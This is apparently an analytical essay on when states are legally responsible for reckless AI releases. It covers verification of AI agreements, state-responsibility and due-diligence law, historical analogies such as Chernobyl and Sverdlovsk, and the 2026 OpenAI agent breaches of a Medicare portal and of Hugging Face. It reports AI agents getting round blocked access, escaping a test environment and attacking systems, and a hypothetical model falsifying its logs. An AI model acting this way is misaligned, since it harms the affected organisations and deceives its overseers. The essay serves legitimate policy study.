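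An overruled objection is the most direct evidence of recklessness, and probably the hardest to get. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblower programmes among the methods that states could use soonest, but they warn that success depends on how many people share a secret and how loyal they are. In the hospital case, dozens of engineers might know that the model had falsified its logs, while only a handful of officials knew who had pressed for its release. A whistleblower would therefore be more likely to reveal the fault than the order to release the model. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document how they weigh risks against other aims, and why. Requiring officials to do the same would create a written record of the order.

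Staffing and computing are weaker evidence, because a small safety team may do excellent work and a large one may have no power to delay a release. They become more useful when inspectors can compare them with a promise the company has made. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of commitments to invest in safety.

Incidents are the one kind of evidence that a developer doesn't fully control, because the victims have records too. Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wrote that he sometimes wondered what would have happened if the company had kept quiet.

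### How much a failed test reveals

Suppose a foreign government learns that a developer released a model two weeks after it failed a serious safety test. The government considers three explanations. The state behind the release may be malicious and want the model to cause harm. It may be reckless, meaning it read the result and went ahead because a rival was close. Or it may be careless, meaning nobody in authority looked at the result.

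Suppose also that the observer initially thinks malice, recklessness and carelessness are equally likely. It estimates that the chance of seeing a failed test followed by a quick release is 0.5 if the state is malicious, 0.6 if it is reckless and 0.1 if it is careless. The last figure is low because careless developers seldom run serious tests. All these numbers are invented.

To update its beliefs, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the matching estimate, then divides each product by their total, which is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.4. This gives about 0.42 for malice, 0.50 for recklessness and 0.08 for carelessness. The evidence makes carelessness unlikely but hardly separates recklessness from malice, because malicious and reckless states would both release the model quickly.

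The result also depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand.

| Observer | Starting belief: malicious / reckless / careless | Belief after the quick release |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33% / 33% / 33% | 42% / 50% / 8% |
| Hostile | 60% / 30% / 10% | 61% / 37% / 2% |
| Trusting | 10% / 30% / 60% | 17% / 62% / 21% |

A hostile observer becomes more certain that the state wanted the harm, while a trusting one decides that the state was probably reckless. If American officials learned this about a Chinese model and Chinese officials learned it about an American one, each side could conclude that the other was malicious.

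A memo could separate the explanations better. Suppose the neutral observer obtains one in which officials discuss the failed test and decide to go ahead because the rival is six weeks behind. If the chance of finding such a memo is 50 per cent under a reckless government, 10 per cent under a malicious one and 2 per cent under a careless one, the probability of recklessness rises to 85 per cent and that of malice falls to 14 per cent. But a malicious government might write the memo as cover. If that possibility raises the chance of finding the memo under a malicious government to 40 per cent, the probability of recklessness is only about 60 per cent. Inspectors would therefore need to find out when the memo was written and who received it.

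Under a rule that requires only recklessness, the neutral observer doesn't need to distinguish malice from recklessness. It can add the two probabilities and be 92 per cent sure that the state was at least reckless. That is well above Carlson's standard of more likely than not and enough for a complaint, though hardly enough for sabotage that only the state's malice would justify.

The engineers may have repaired the model during the two weeks, an innocent explanation that the calculation leaves out. Inspectors should ask about this first, and a careful government could answer by showing them the repair and a new test result.

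The phrase "purposes unknown" in nuclear safeguards suggests how to apply a rule against releasing failed models. A state that released such a model would breach the rule if it could not show what had changed since the test. Carlson cautions that the IAEA's board cannot treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion. Likewise, an unexplained release would break the rule but would not prove that officials had read the test result.

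### What inspectors could check today

Most studies of AI verification deal with computing. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods. Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts, similar to those of nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would confirm that a state was using its declared computing as it claimed and look for computing it had not declared.

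A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues describes six methods, any one of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The other three use security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A determined state could probably get round the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. These conclusions are early, and the paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, had not been formally peer reviewed.

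Visiting a data centre is simpler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively well established, and suggests that checks on exported chips could be a trial for wider agreements. These checks can detect violations but cannot enforce the rules by themselves.

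*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that letting inspectors into data centres can often replace technical methods that nobody has perfected. But rivals are least willing to grant this kind of access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds workable approaches for some agreements but severe political obstacles to others, such as detailed rules for AI in weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing research on verification could also help evaders.

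Even with perfect monitoring of chips, inspectors would learn little about a laboratory's caution, because a careful laboratory and a reckless one can use the same number of chips for the same number of months. Scher and Thiergart recognise that an ideal agreement might let a project proceed only after international approval of its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They chose to study limits on computing instead because the science of AI safety was too undeveloped for anyone to judge such arguments.

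One of Baker and colleagues' examples is closer to the hospital case, a rule that developers may deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks and judged them manageable. To enforce it, inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use was the one that had passed. This would catch a developer that tested a safe version and released a different one. But Baker and colleagues caution that a model can pass and still be dangerous if the test measures the wrong thing.

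### Sacks's claim about China

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until May 2026 and still advises President Trump, thinks inspectors could not check China's promises. He argued on Fox News in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the Cold War offered no guide, because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if American developers paused (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He does not oppose all contact, and in May he thought talks on common interests were worth exploring (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

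His claim is strongest for a promise to pause all advanced research, because a small team working on better training methods looks much like any other office. A large data centre would be harder to hide. Baker and colleagues deliberately left smaller projects out of their study.

The claim is much weaker for narrower promises. If Beijing agreed to admit inspectors to listed data centres, Washington would know at once whether it had let them in. If Beijing promised not to release models that falsified logs in an agreed test, foreign engineers could often check, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. These checks would catch some broken promises, but only after the release, when nobody could recall the copies, and a failure would not show that officials had known about it.

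This check would be harder to apply to the United States. Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company's service and would have to trust that the company was giving them the same version as everyone else. American promises can also be too vague to check. The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, records a belief that each company "should" adopt certain controls. A former official who negotiated security agreements for the US government pointed out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that such wording is unfalsifiable. By Sacks's standard, Beijing should not rely on the accord either. Before the September summit, a Chinese social media account linked to state media similarly demanded that Washington first show that its safety rules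 worked on its own companies.

Neither government has an obvious office to receive inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. The American evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and incomplete. The think tank IFP has recommended using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, and that work would have to include choosing an office in each country to receive inspectors.

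Sacks also overlooks the danger of not checking. Matt Sheehan, whom Thorbecke quotes, warned that unless leaders on both sides can see some of each other's work, they will assume that the other is sacrificing safety "in a reckless race". Modest checks could correct that belief where it is wrong, even if they could not support a general pause.

### When a report becomes evidence

Much of the evidence of recklessness would have to come from people whom it could incriminate, and a government that expects punishment for what it discloses has a reason to disclose less. Suppose its agent has broken into foreign computers. Reporting the break-in brings a penalty P. If the government hides it, others find out with probability d, and the government then pays P plus an extra penalty C for the concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if

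P < d(P + C),

which simplifies to C > P(1 − d)/d.

If others would discover the break-in one time in five, the added penalty for hiding it has to be more than four times the penalty for the break-in. If they would discover it half the time, the added penalty only has to exceed the penalty for the break-in. Other states can't rely on any court to impose a very large penalty on the United States or China, so they would do better to raise the chance of discovery or reduce the penalty for what a government reports.

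Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough documentation helps responsible developers, and cite nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can greatly reduce an operator's liability. This makes sense for an operator whose records show care, but a racing government's records might show that it read the warning and ignored it. Kierans and colleagues also describe how nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures continued. Officials who feared punishment for ignoring a written warning might similarly ask engineers to stop putting warnings in writing.

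One compromise would protect reports of faults but not what a government does afterwards. In the hospital case, the government would face no penalty for reporting that the model had falsified its logs, but it would face one if it then released the model unrepaired. Most governments would have little to fear from this, except one that already means to release the model unrepaired, because its report would prove that it knew of the fault. To discourage silence as well, other states could treat a missing test report as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate with inspectors a violation, and nuclear inspectors already treat such a refusal as a sign of something worse.

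Victims have less reason to hide what happened, since they would not face the penalty. They may still keep quiet to protect their reputations or because they do not know who attacked them. A hospital in the third country could report that its network had failed, and perhaps trace the failure to the model, but it could not know that engineers had asked for four months to repair it.

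## Who is to blame in international law

The third country may not need to know what the engineers asked for, because under international law a state can be responsible for harm even if nobody proves that its officials wanted or foresaw it. This makes a legal claim easier to bring than an accusation of recklessness, but winning the claim would establish little about how badly the officials behaved.

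### A wrongful act without bad intent

The basic rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts that the United Nations set up to write down and develop international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of rules that bind every state.

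Article 2 sets two conditions for a wrongful act. The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning the law treats it as the state's own, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. A failure to act can also meet these conditions.

The Commission rejected an intention to harm as a general third condition. It wrote in paragraph 10 of its commentary on article 2 that, unless the obligation refers to a state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Genocide is an exception because the treaty against it defines the crime by an intent to destroy a group. Breaching other obligations may require knowledge, negligence or a lack of due diligence, and the Commission did not presume any of these standards. Whether recklessness matters in law therefore depends on which obligation the state allegedly broke.

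Under article 3, conduct that is legal at home can still be wrongful internationally. The government in the hospital case could not defend itself by pointing out that its own law allowed the release.

### When a company's conduct is the state's

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and international law does not normally treat a company's actions as those of its government. The Commission's articles set out several exceptions. The table lists the main ones, with invented examples.

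| Article | When conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state acts, such as a ministry, an army or a court. | A defence ministry runs its own hacking model. |
| 5 | Domestic law gives a body governmental powers, and the body is using them. | A company's model decides visa applications under a law that gives the company this job. |
| 8 | People act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. | Officials order a company to release a model. |
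| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. | After a company's agent breaks into foreign computers, its government endorses the break-in and keeps the access. |

Article 4 is the easiest to apply. *Australia's OEWG non-paper*, which the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT) wrote for United Nations talks on cyber security, treats a hostile operation by another country's defence department as attributable to that country without further argument.

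Article 8 is harder to satisfy, because money and influence are not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that the United States was not responsible for every abuse by the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed, trained and paid, because there was no proof that it controlled the particular operations in which the abuses happened. By the same standard, a Chinese laboratory with state investors and an American one with defence contracts remain private actors until a government directs the conduct in question.

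In the hospital case, officials pressed the company to release its model on schedule. Article 8 would cover a formal order but might not cover a series of anxious telephone calls. The third country could avoid this argument by complaining about the officials' own conduct. They were acting as an organ of the state when they read the warning and refused the engineers their four months, so article 4 covers the refusal.

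Lawyers also disagree about AI systems that do something nobody told them to do. The scholar Bérénice Boutin thought that when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate, the causal link is too weak to hold the state responsible. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholarship, criticised this view, arguing that causation has no place in attribution because any act of a state organ belongs to the state. Article 7 supports this argument for an army's own system, since a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their orders. It does not cover a company acting on instructions under article 8. In such cases, the Commission distinguished conduct incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. A model that shuts down hospitals while doing a routine task could fall into either category.

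### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for failing to control a company, even when the company's conduct does not count as the state's own. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the ICJ decided in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and did nothing to warn passing ships.

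The court inferred from circumstances, such as how closely Albania watched the channel, that Albania knew about the mines. It reasoned that a foreign victim can seldom get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it should be allowed to rely on inference. A government that knows a model breaks into computers, and says nothing while the company sells it abroad, is in a similar position. The analogy is imperfect because the mines were a known danger in a known place, whereas officials may have only a rough idea of what a faulty model will do.

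In Pulp Mills (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform Argentina and negotiate before authorising construction, although it did not find that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river. A state can therefore break international law before any harm occurs. However, the duties to inform and negotiate came from a treaty between the two countries, and no comparable treaty covers AI.

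*Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) sets out the International Law Commission's general draft rules for activities that are lawful but dangerous to other countries. The state where the activity takes place must "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. The definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which suits AI because a government would not escape the duty by showing that loss of control was unlikely.

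Under these articles, the government in the hospital case would have had to authorise the release in advance, after assessing the harm it might do abroad. If the assessment showed a serious risk, the government would have had to notify the countries likely to be affected and send them the technical information. It would then have had to wait up to six months for their response, compared with the four months the engineers had asked for.

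A racing government would find ways to resist. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, although it must still share as much as it can. Test results reveal what a model can do, so officials could withhold many of them in good faith. It would also be hard to decide whom to notify, because a dam threatens the countries downstream, while people can run a released model almost anywhere.

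In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ applied the duty of prevention to a worldwide danger. It said that states must use stringent due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. Under the opinion, the wrongful act is the state's own failure to take appropriate action, for example when it licenses or subsidises fossil fuels. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government that hurried a laboratory along could be responsible without proof that it controlled the laboratory.

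Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerned the environment. The court could also rely on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent for AI, but experts disagree far more about the probability of an AI disaster than about whether emissions warm the planet. A government accused of ignoring the science on AI could therefore more easily dispute what the science was.

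### Whether the duty covers software

Article 1 restricts the prevention articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a limit that matters a great deal for AI. The Commission explained in its commentary that the harm must follow from a physical quality of the activity itself. It wanted to exclude damage from policies such as a change in interest rates.

A cloud of toxic gas from a chemical plant clearly qualifies. The hospital case is harder because only software reached the hospitals, although the patients' deaths are certainly physical and the articles cover harm to people. The third country's lawyers would argue that ventilators stopped working, which is a physical consequence by any ordinary standard. The other side would answer that nothing physical about the model crossed the border. If an agent had only copied files, the third country's lawyers could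 not argue that there was a physical consequence.

The Corfu Channel duty has no such limit, and many governments think it applies to computer networks. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, treats it as existing law that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. It lists twelve supporters, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada appear to have doubts. Neither the United States nor China is among the listed supporters, which makes the duty harder to invoke against either of them.

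Even supporters disagree about how early a state must act. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, takes the view that a state must stop seriously harmful operations that are under way or about to begin, but has no general duty to prevent operations that might happen later. On this view, a warning that a model might misbehave after release could come too early to oblige a government to act.

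Legal scholars have tried to extend the duty. The ILA Reporter's *Old decisions for the modern age* (2022) argued that a state might "possibly" be liable if it failed to exercise due diligence against malicious cyber activity on its territory. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) considered managing AI risks through due diligence obligations in international law. If such obligations cover private development, a state that fails to regulate a dangerous AI industry may already be breaking the law, even without a new treaty. This seems a reasonable reading of Corfu Channel and Pulp Mills, but no international court has yet applied it to an AI developer, and the governments with the most to lose from it have not endorsed it.

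### One standard for careless and reckless states

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that takes every measure one could reasonably expect has met it even if a disaster follows. A state breaches the duty by taking too few measures, whether its officials read a warning and ignored it or never ordered a test. In criminal law, ignoring the warning would be recklessness and failing to order a test would be negligence, but in international law both would be the same breach.

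This helps the victim because the case no longer depends on the facts that are hardest to prove. It also gives governments less reason to avoid bad news. Under the Commission's commentary on the prevention articles, states should make reasonable efforts to inform themselves of foreseeable dangers, so a state that dismissed its AI experts could not use its resulting ignorance as a defence.

The remedies in international law barely depend on how badly a state behaved. A state that commits a wrongful act must stop and make full reparation, and compensation depends on the damage. Suppose two governments each let a faulty AI model do 50 million dollars of damage to foreign hospitals. One had received a written warning, and the other had not asked for tests. Each would owe 50 million dollars, because general international law does not provide for punitive damages.

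Ordinary reparation covers the damage but adds nothing for concealment or for ignoring a warning, which weakens deterrence. If victims discover who was responsible in only one case out of five, a government will pay an average of 10 million dollars for 50 million dollars of damage. A government that believes a race will decide its future is unlikely to slow down to save that amount.

Fault can still affect how the injured state may respond. A state can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make a wrongdoer comply, such as suspending obligations under a trade treaty. Under article 51, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act. A state could argue that ignoring a written warning is graver than overlooking a test and therefore justifies a firmer response. Nobody has worked out how much firmer, and a small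 country might not dare to take countermeasures against the United States or China.

### "They were racing too"

Under a basic principle recognised by the International Law Commission, each state is responsible for its own conduct and obligations, even when another state is also responsible. A racing government's argument that it should not take all the blame because its rival was equally careless would therefore not be a defence against a third country harmed by the race. If both racers contributed to the harm, that country could bring claims against both.

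A racer could also argue that holding back would have made no difference, because the rival would have released something just as dangerous. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, which depends on whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. In the hospital case, delay would have prevented those particular deaths, and the warning had made them foreseeable. The racer's argument is stronger for a disaster such as the loss of control of a superintelligence, which either side might have caused.

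The ICJ dealt with a similar excuse in 2007, when it held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Serbia could not escape its duty by showing that its own efforts would have been insufficient, because several states acting together might have succeeded. But the court awarded no compensation for this failure, since it could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the killings. A racing state that argues that its restraint would have been futile might likewise be held responsible but owe no compensation.

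A subtler version of the defence is that due diligence depends on what it is reasonable to expect, and if both leading states cut corners, their conduct may start to look like the normal standard. The prevention articles offer some protection against this. Under article 10, states weighing what precautions are fair should consider the standards that the endangered state applies to similar activities. A country that required developers to test their agents thoroughly could therefore cite its own rules against a foreign government that did not.

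### Speed as a necessity

Under article 25 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity can excuse a state that breaks an obligation in an emergency. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency.

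The hospital case would probably meet only one part of this test, that an essential interest was at stake, because national security is essential. The government had other options, such as releasing the system to a small group of users while the engineers worked on the fault. A rival six weeks behind is not obviously an imminent danger. The patients' lives were an essential interest of the third country. If the government had been racing for years, it had also helped to create the emergency it used as its defence.

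The danger that racing states fear is often years away, which makes it harder to call imminent. Hungary cited environmental dangers to justify abandoning a dam project, and in 1997 the ICJ accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Hungary could not show this, and the court also found that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. A government that feared permanent domination by a rival's superintelligence would have to show that the rival was going to build it, would keep control of it and would use it to dominate permanently. On the public evidence, neither Washington nor Beijing could come close to proving this about the other.

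A government might do better to raise national security earlier, when the question is what due diligence required. Article 10 of the prevention articles allows states to weigh an activity's importance to the country that carries it out against the potential harm to others. The article lists social, economic and technical advantages, but the list is open, so a government could add security. It would then be arguing that its precautions were adequate in the circumstances, and would not have to meet the conditions of article 25. The third country could reply that its patients received none of those advantages.

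### When the state runs the AI itself

If a state's own armed forces operate an AI system, attribution is easy and the dispute is over the standard of care. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a passing ship for an attacker and sinks it, the state would be responsible under strict liability however careful it had been, but under a standard of reasonableness only if it had failed to act as a reasonable state would have.

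International law does not settle the choice clearly. On a strict reading, the UN Charter permits self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", and in this example none occurred. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might be excusable when a state has to react on the spot. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* similarly judges a decision by the information available when the state made it. For violations of the laws of war, Rebecca Crootof and Yaël Ronen have proposed forms of strict liability, but states have not adopted them.

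A state that fielded a weapon after skipping its tests could not claim to have acted reasonably. For an autonomous system, a reasonable state would need good training data and realistic trials. It could also hire people to hack the system and test it against an imitation of an enemy's system. Some lawyers would require these extra checks as a precaution, even if most states do not yet consider them necessary. A government in a hurry would be tempted to drop them first, because they take time and outsiders cannot easily see that they are missing.

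The "competitive AI system" scenario in the legal literature shows why this last kind of test matters. Two states, A and B, separately build armed underwater drones, and each tests its own in conditions it believes are realistic. A's drones approach B's just outside A's territorial sea and examine them with sonar. B's drones jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones return fire and sink them.

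Neither state wanted a battle, and each drone did what its makers had trained it to do. Both governments might plead force majeure, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control. That might have worked ten years ago. Now that many states are building such drones, the better view is that each government should have expected its drone to meet another state's and tested for it, so both acted unreasonably. The scenario differs from reckless racing because no official had been warned. If an engineer on either side had predicted the battle and asked for time to test against a rival system, that side's government would have been reckless as well as unreasonable, though its legal responsibility would be the same.

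### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some of the data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent reached public and non-public files but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

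Documents that the government later gave to parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how slowly the news travelled. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost two months after the breach. On 10 September it emailed an address that the Australian agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Under the prevention articles, a state must notify others of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means available. An inbox for public tips is not the fastest way to reach a government, but these articles bind states, not companies,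 and this breach was hardly an emergency.

In public, the Australian government blamed OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The press accounts record no Australian claim that the US government was responsible. Australia may have raised the matter privately with the US government. The two were already in dispute over Australia's rules for technology companies, and Australia may have wanted to avoid a second quarrel, but that is a guess.

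Australia had little legal reason to go further. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in the public record suggests that American officials told it to enter the portal, controlled the test or approved of the breach afterwards, so Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 would not attribute its conduct to the United States. Australia, which supports a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, could have argued that the United States had failed to meet that duty in regulating OpenAI. But the duty is to prevent significant or serious harm, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effects "relatively minor". The breach also had no physical consequences, and there is no public evidence that American officials knew of a fault in this agent before June.

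OpenAI's own degree of fault is harder to judge. The company chose to run an internal agent with internet access but without the usual safeguards of its public models, which might have been negligent. Whether it was reckless depends on what its engineers expected the agent to do when a website refused it, and the published documents cover only what happened afterwards.

Australian criminal law did not resolve the matter either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had broken no current law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report citing Australia's ABC, said government sources had thought from the start that a breach of the law was unlikely. But no court has considered whether the agent broke the law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots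 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation.

Australia then turned to regulating companies. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another suggests a criminal offence where a model does harm and its company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wanted to rule out the excuse that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

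The proposed offence resembles due diligence but applies to developers. If American officials had pressed OpenAI to run the agent without safeguards, the company might face prosecution in Australia while the officials did not, because foreign officials generally have immunity for their official acts. The new rules could still help in a later dispute between governments, as evidence of the precautions Australia considers normal, which are relevant under article 10 of the prevention articles.

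### Hugging Face and the next incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was more serious technically, but it is an even weaker basis for a claim against a state. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so no foreign government was the obvious victim. Blame again fell mainly on the company, OpenAI, which admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment. An Australian expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* argued that the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance", pointing to OpenAI's possible trillion-dollar stock-market listing and to Moonshot, a Chinese company that claimed its new model outperformed American ones. Such commercial pressure may explain why a company took a risk, but it does not make the company's government legally responsible.

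These incidents make it harder for governments to plead ignorance. In June 2026, American officials could have said they had no particular reason to expect an AI agent to break into a foreign government's website. By October, both American and Chinese officials had public reports of several such break-ins. If an agent from a laboratory in either country now caused serious damage abroad, the victim could point to those reports, as Britain pointed to Albania's watch over the Corfu Channel. The victim would still have to show that the government had done less than reasonable regulation would have required.

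## Four earlier cases of dangerous state conduct

No government has yet been held responsible for an AI disaster, so the best evidence of how states respond to another state's recklessness comes from other technologies. Other governments described Chernobyl, Sverdlovsk, Flight PS752 and Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test in very different terms. Iran was responsible for Flight PS752 and the Soviet Union or Russia for the other three, but the United States and China have done some comparable things.

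### Chernobyl, 1986

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. They had disabled several safety systems and let the reactor's power fall too low. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

The button made things worse because the control rods, which were supposed to stop the nuclear reaction, had graphite tips that briefly sped it up as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had noticed this fault in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania. According to a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, the designers then told other plants that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but they never imposed the restriction.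 It was the designers' job to pass on such a warning, so the Soviet state arguably knew of the danger, even if the operators running the test did not.

Soviet officials evacuated the nearest town about 36 hours after the explosion but told other countries nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the disaster on television until 14 May.

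Other governments called Chernobyl an accident and criticised Soviet secrecy. In early May, G7 leaders offered sympathy and help, and urged Moscow to share what it knew. That August, Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly open account in Vienna, although they mostly blamed the operators. The Advisory Group largely accepted this explanation at first, and fully recognised the role of the design faults only in 1992. By then a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director and two colleagues to ten years in a labour camp.

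No state claimed compensation from the Soviet Union, although fallout contaminated farmland across Europe. Britain restricted the sale of some sheep until 2012. Several governments, including Sweden's and Britain's, reserved the right to claim. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability, so a claimant would have had to rely on general principles of law. Governments with their own reactors may also have been wary of setting a precedent.

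Governments did agree on two treaties within five months. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others promptly when an accident may release radiation that threatens their safety. A companion convention sets out how countries can request and provide help. Neither treaty makes the responsible state pay for damage abroad. The duty to notify begins only after an accident, so it would not have required anyone to report the fault that engineers found in 1983. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how states run their plants, came eight years later.

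Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type, for instance by making the emergency shutdown faster. It is less clear that Moscow became more open. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

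### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city in the Urals. They killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Relying on colleagues' accounts, Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who later defected, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

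If Alibek was right, the leak was a careless accident, but the work was deliberate. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making germ weapons, and then built a huge secret programme to make them. Soviet officials knew they were breaking the treaty, but they did not want anyone in Sverdlovsk to die. Making anthrax for weapons in a city of more than a million people was arguably reckless even with every filter in place.

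The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some influential American scientists believed this, according to PBS. President Carter's officials suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory and publicly accused Moscow of violating the convention. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin, but Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, eventually admitted that military researchers working on a germ weapon had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979.

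A team of Russian and American researchers confirmed that the spores had come from the military laboratory. They interviewed survivors over two years, consulted Russian public health records, and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of it. Chas Bartolome notes that this confirmed only half of the American allegations. The location of a leak does not show what the spores were for, and the convention allows research on protection against disease. The evidence of a weapons programme came from defectors and from Yeltsin's admission. Bartolome also quotes a description of the explanations Soviet officials gave foreign audiences in 1986 and 1988 as "a consciously contrived fraud".

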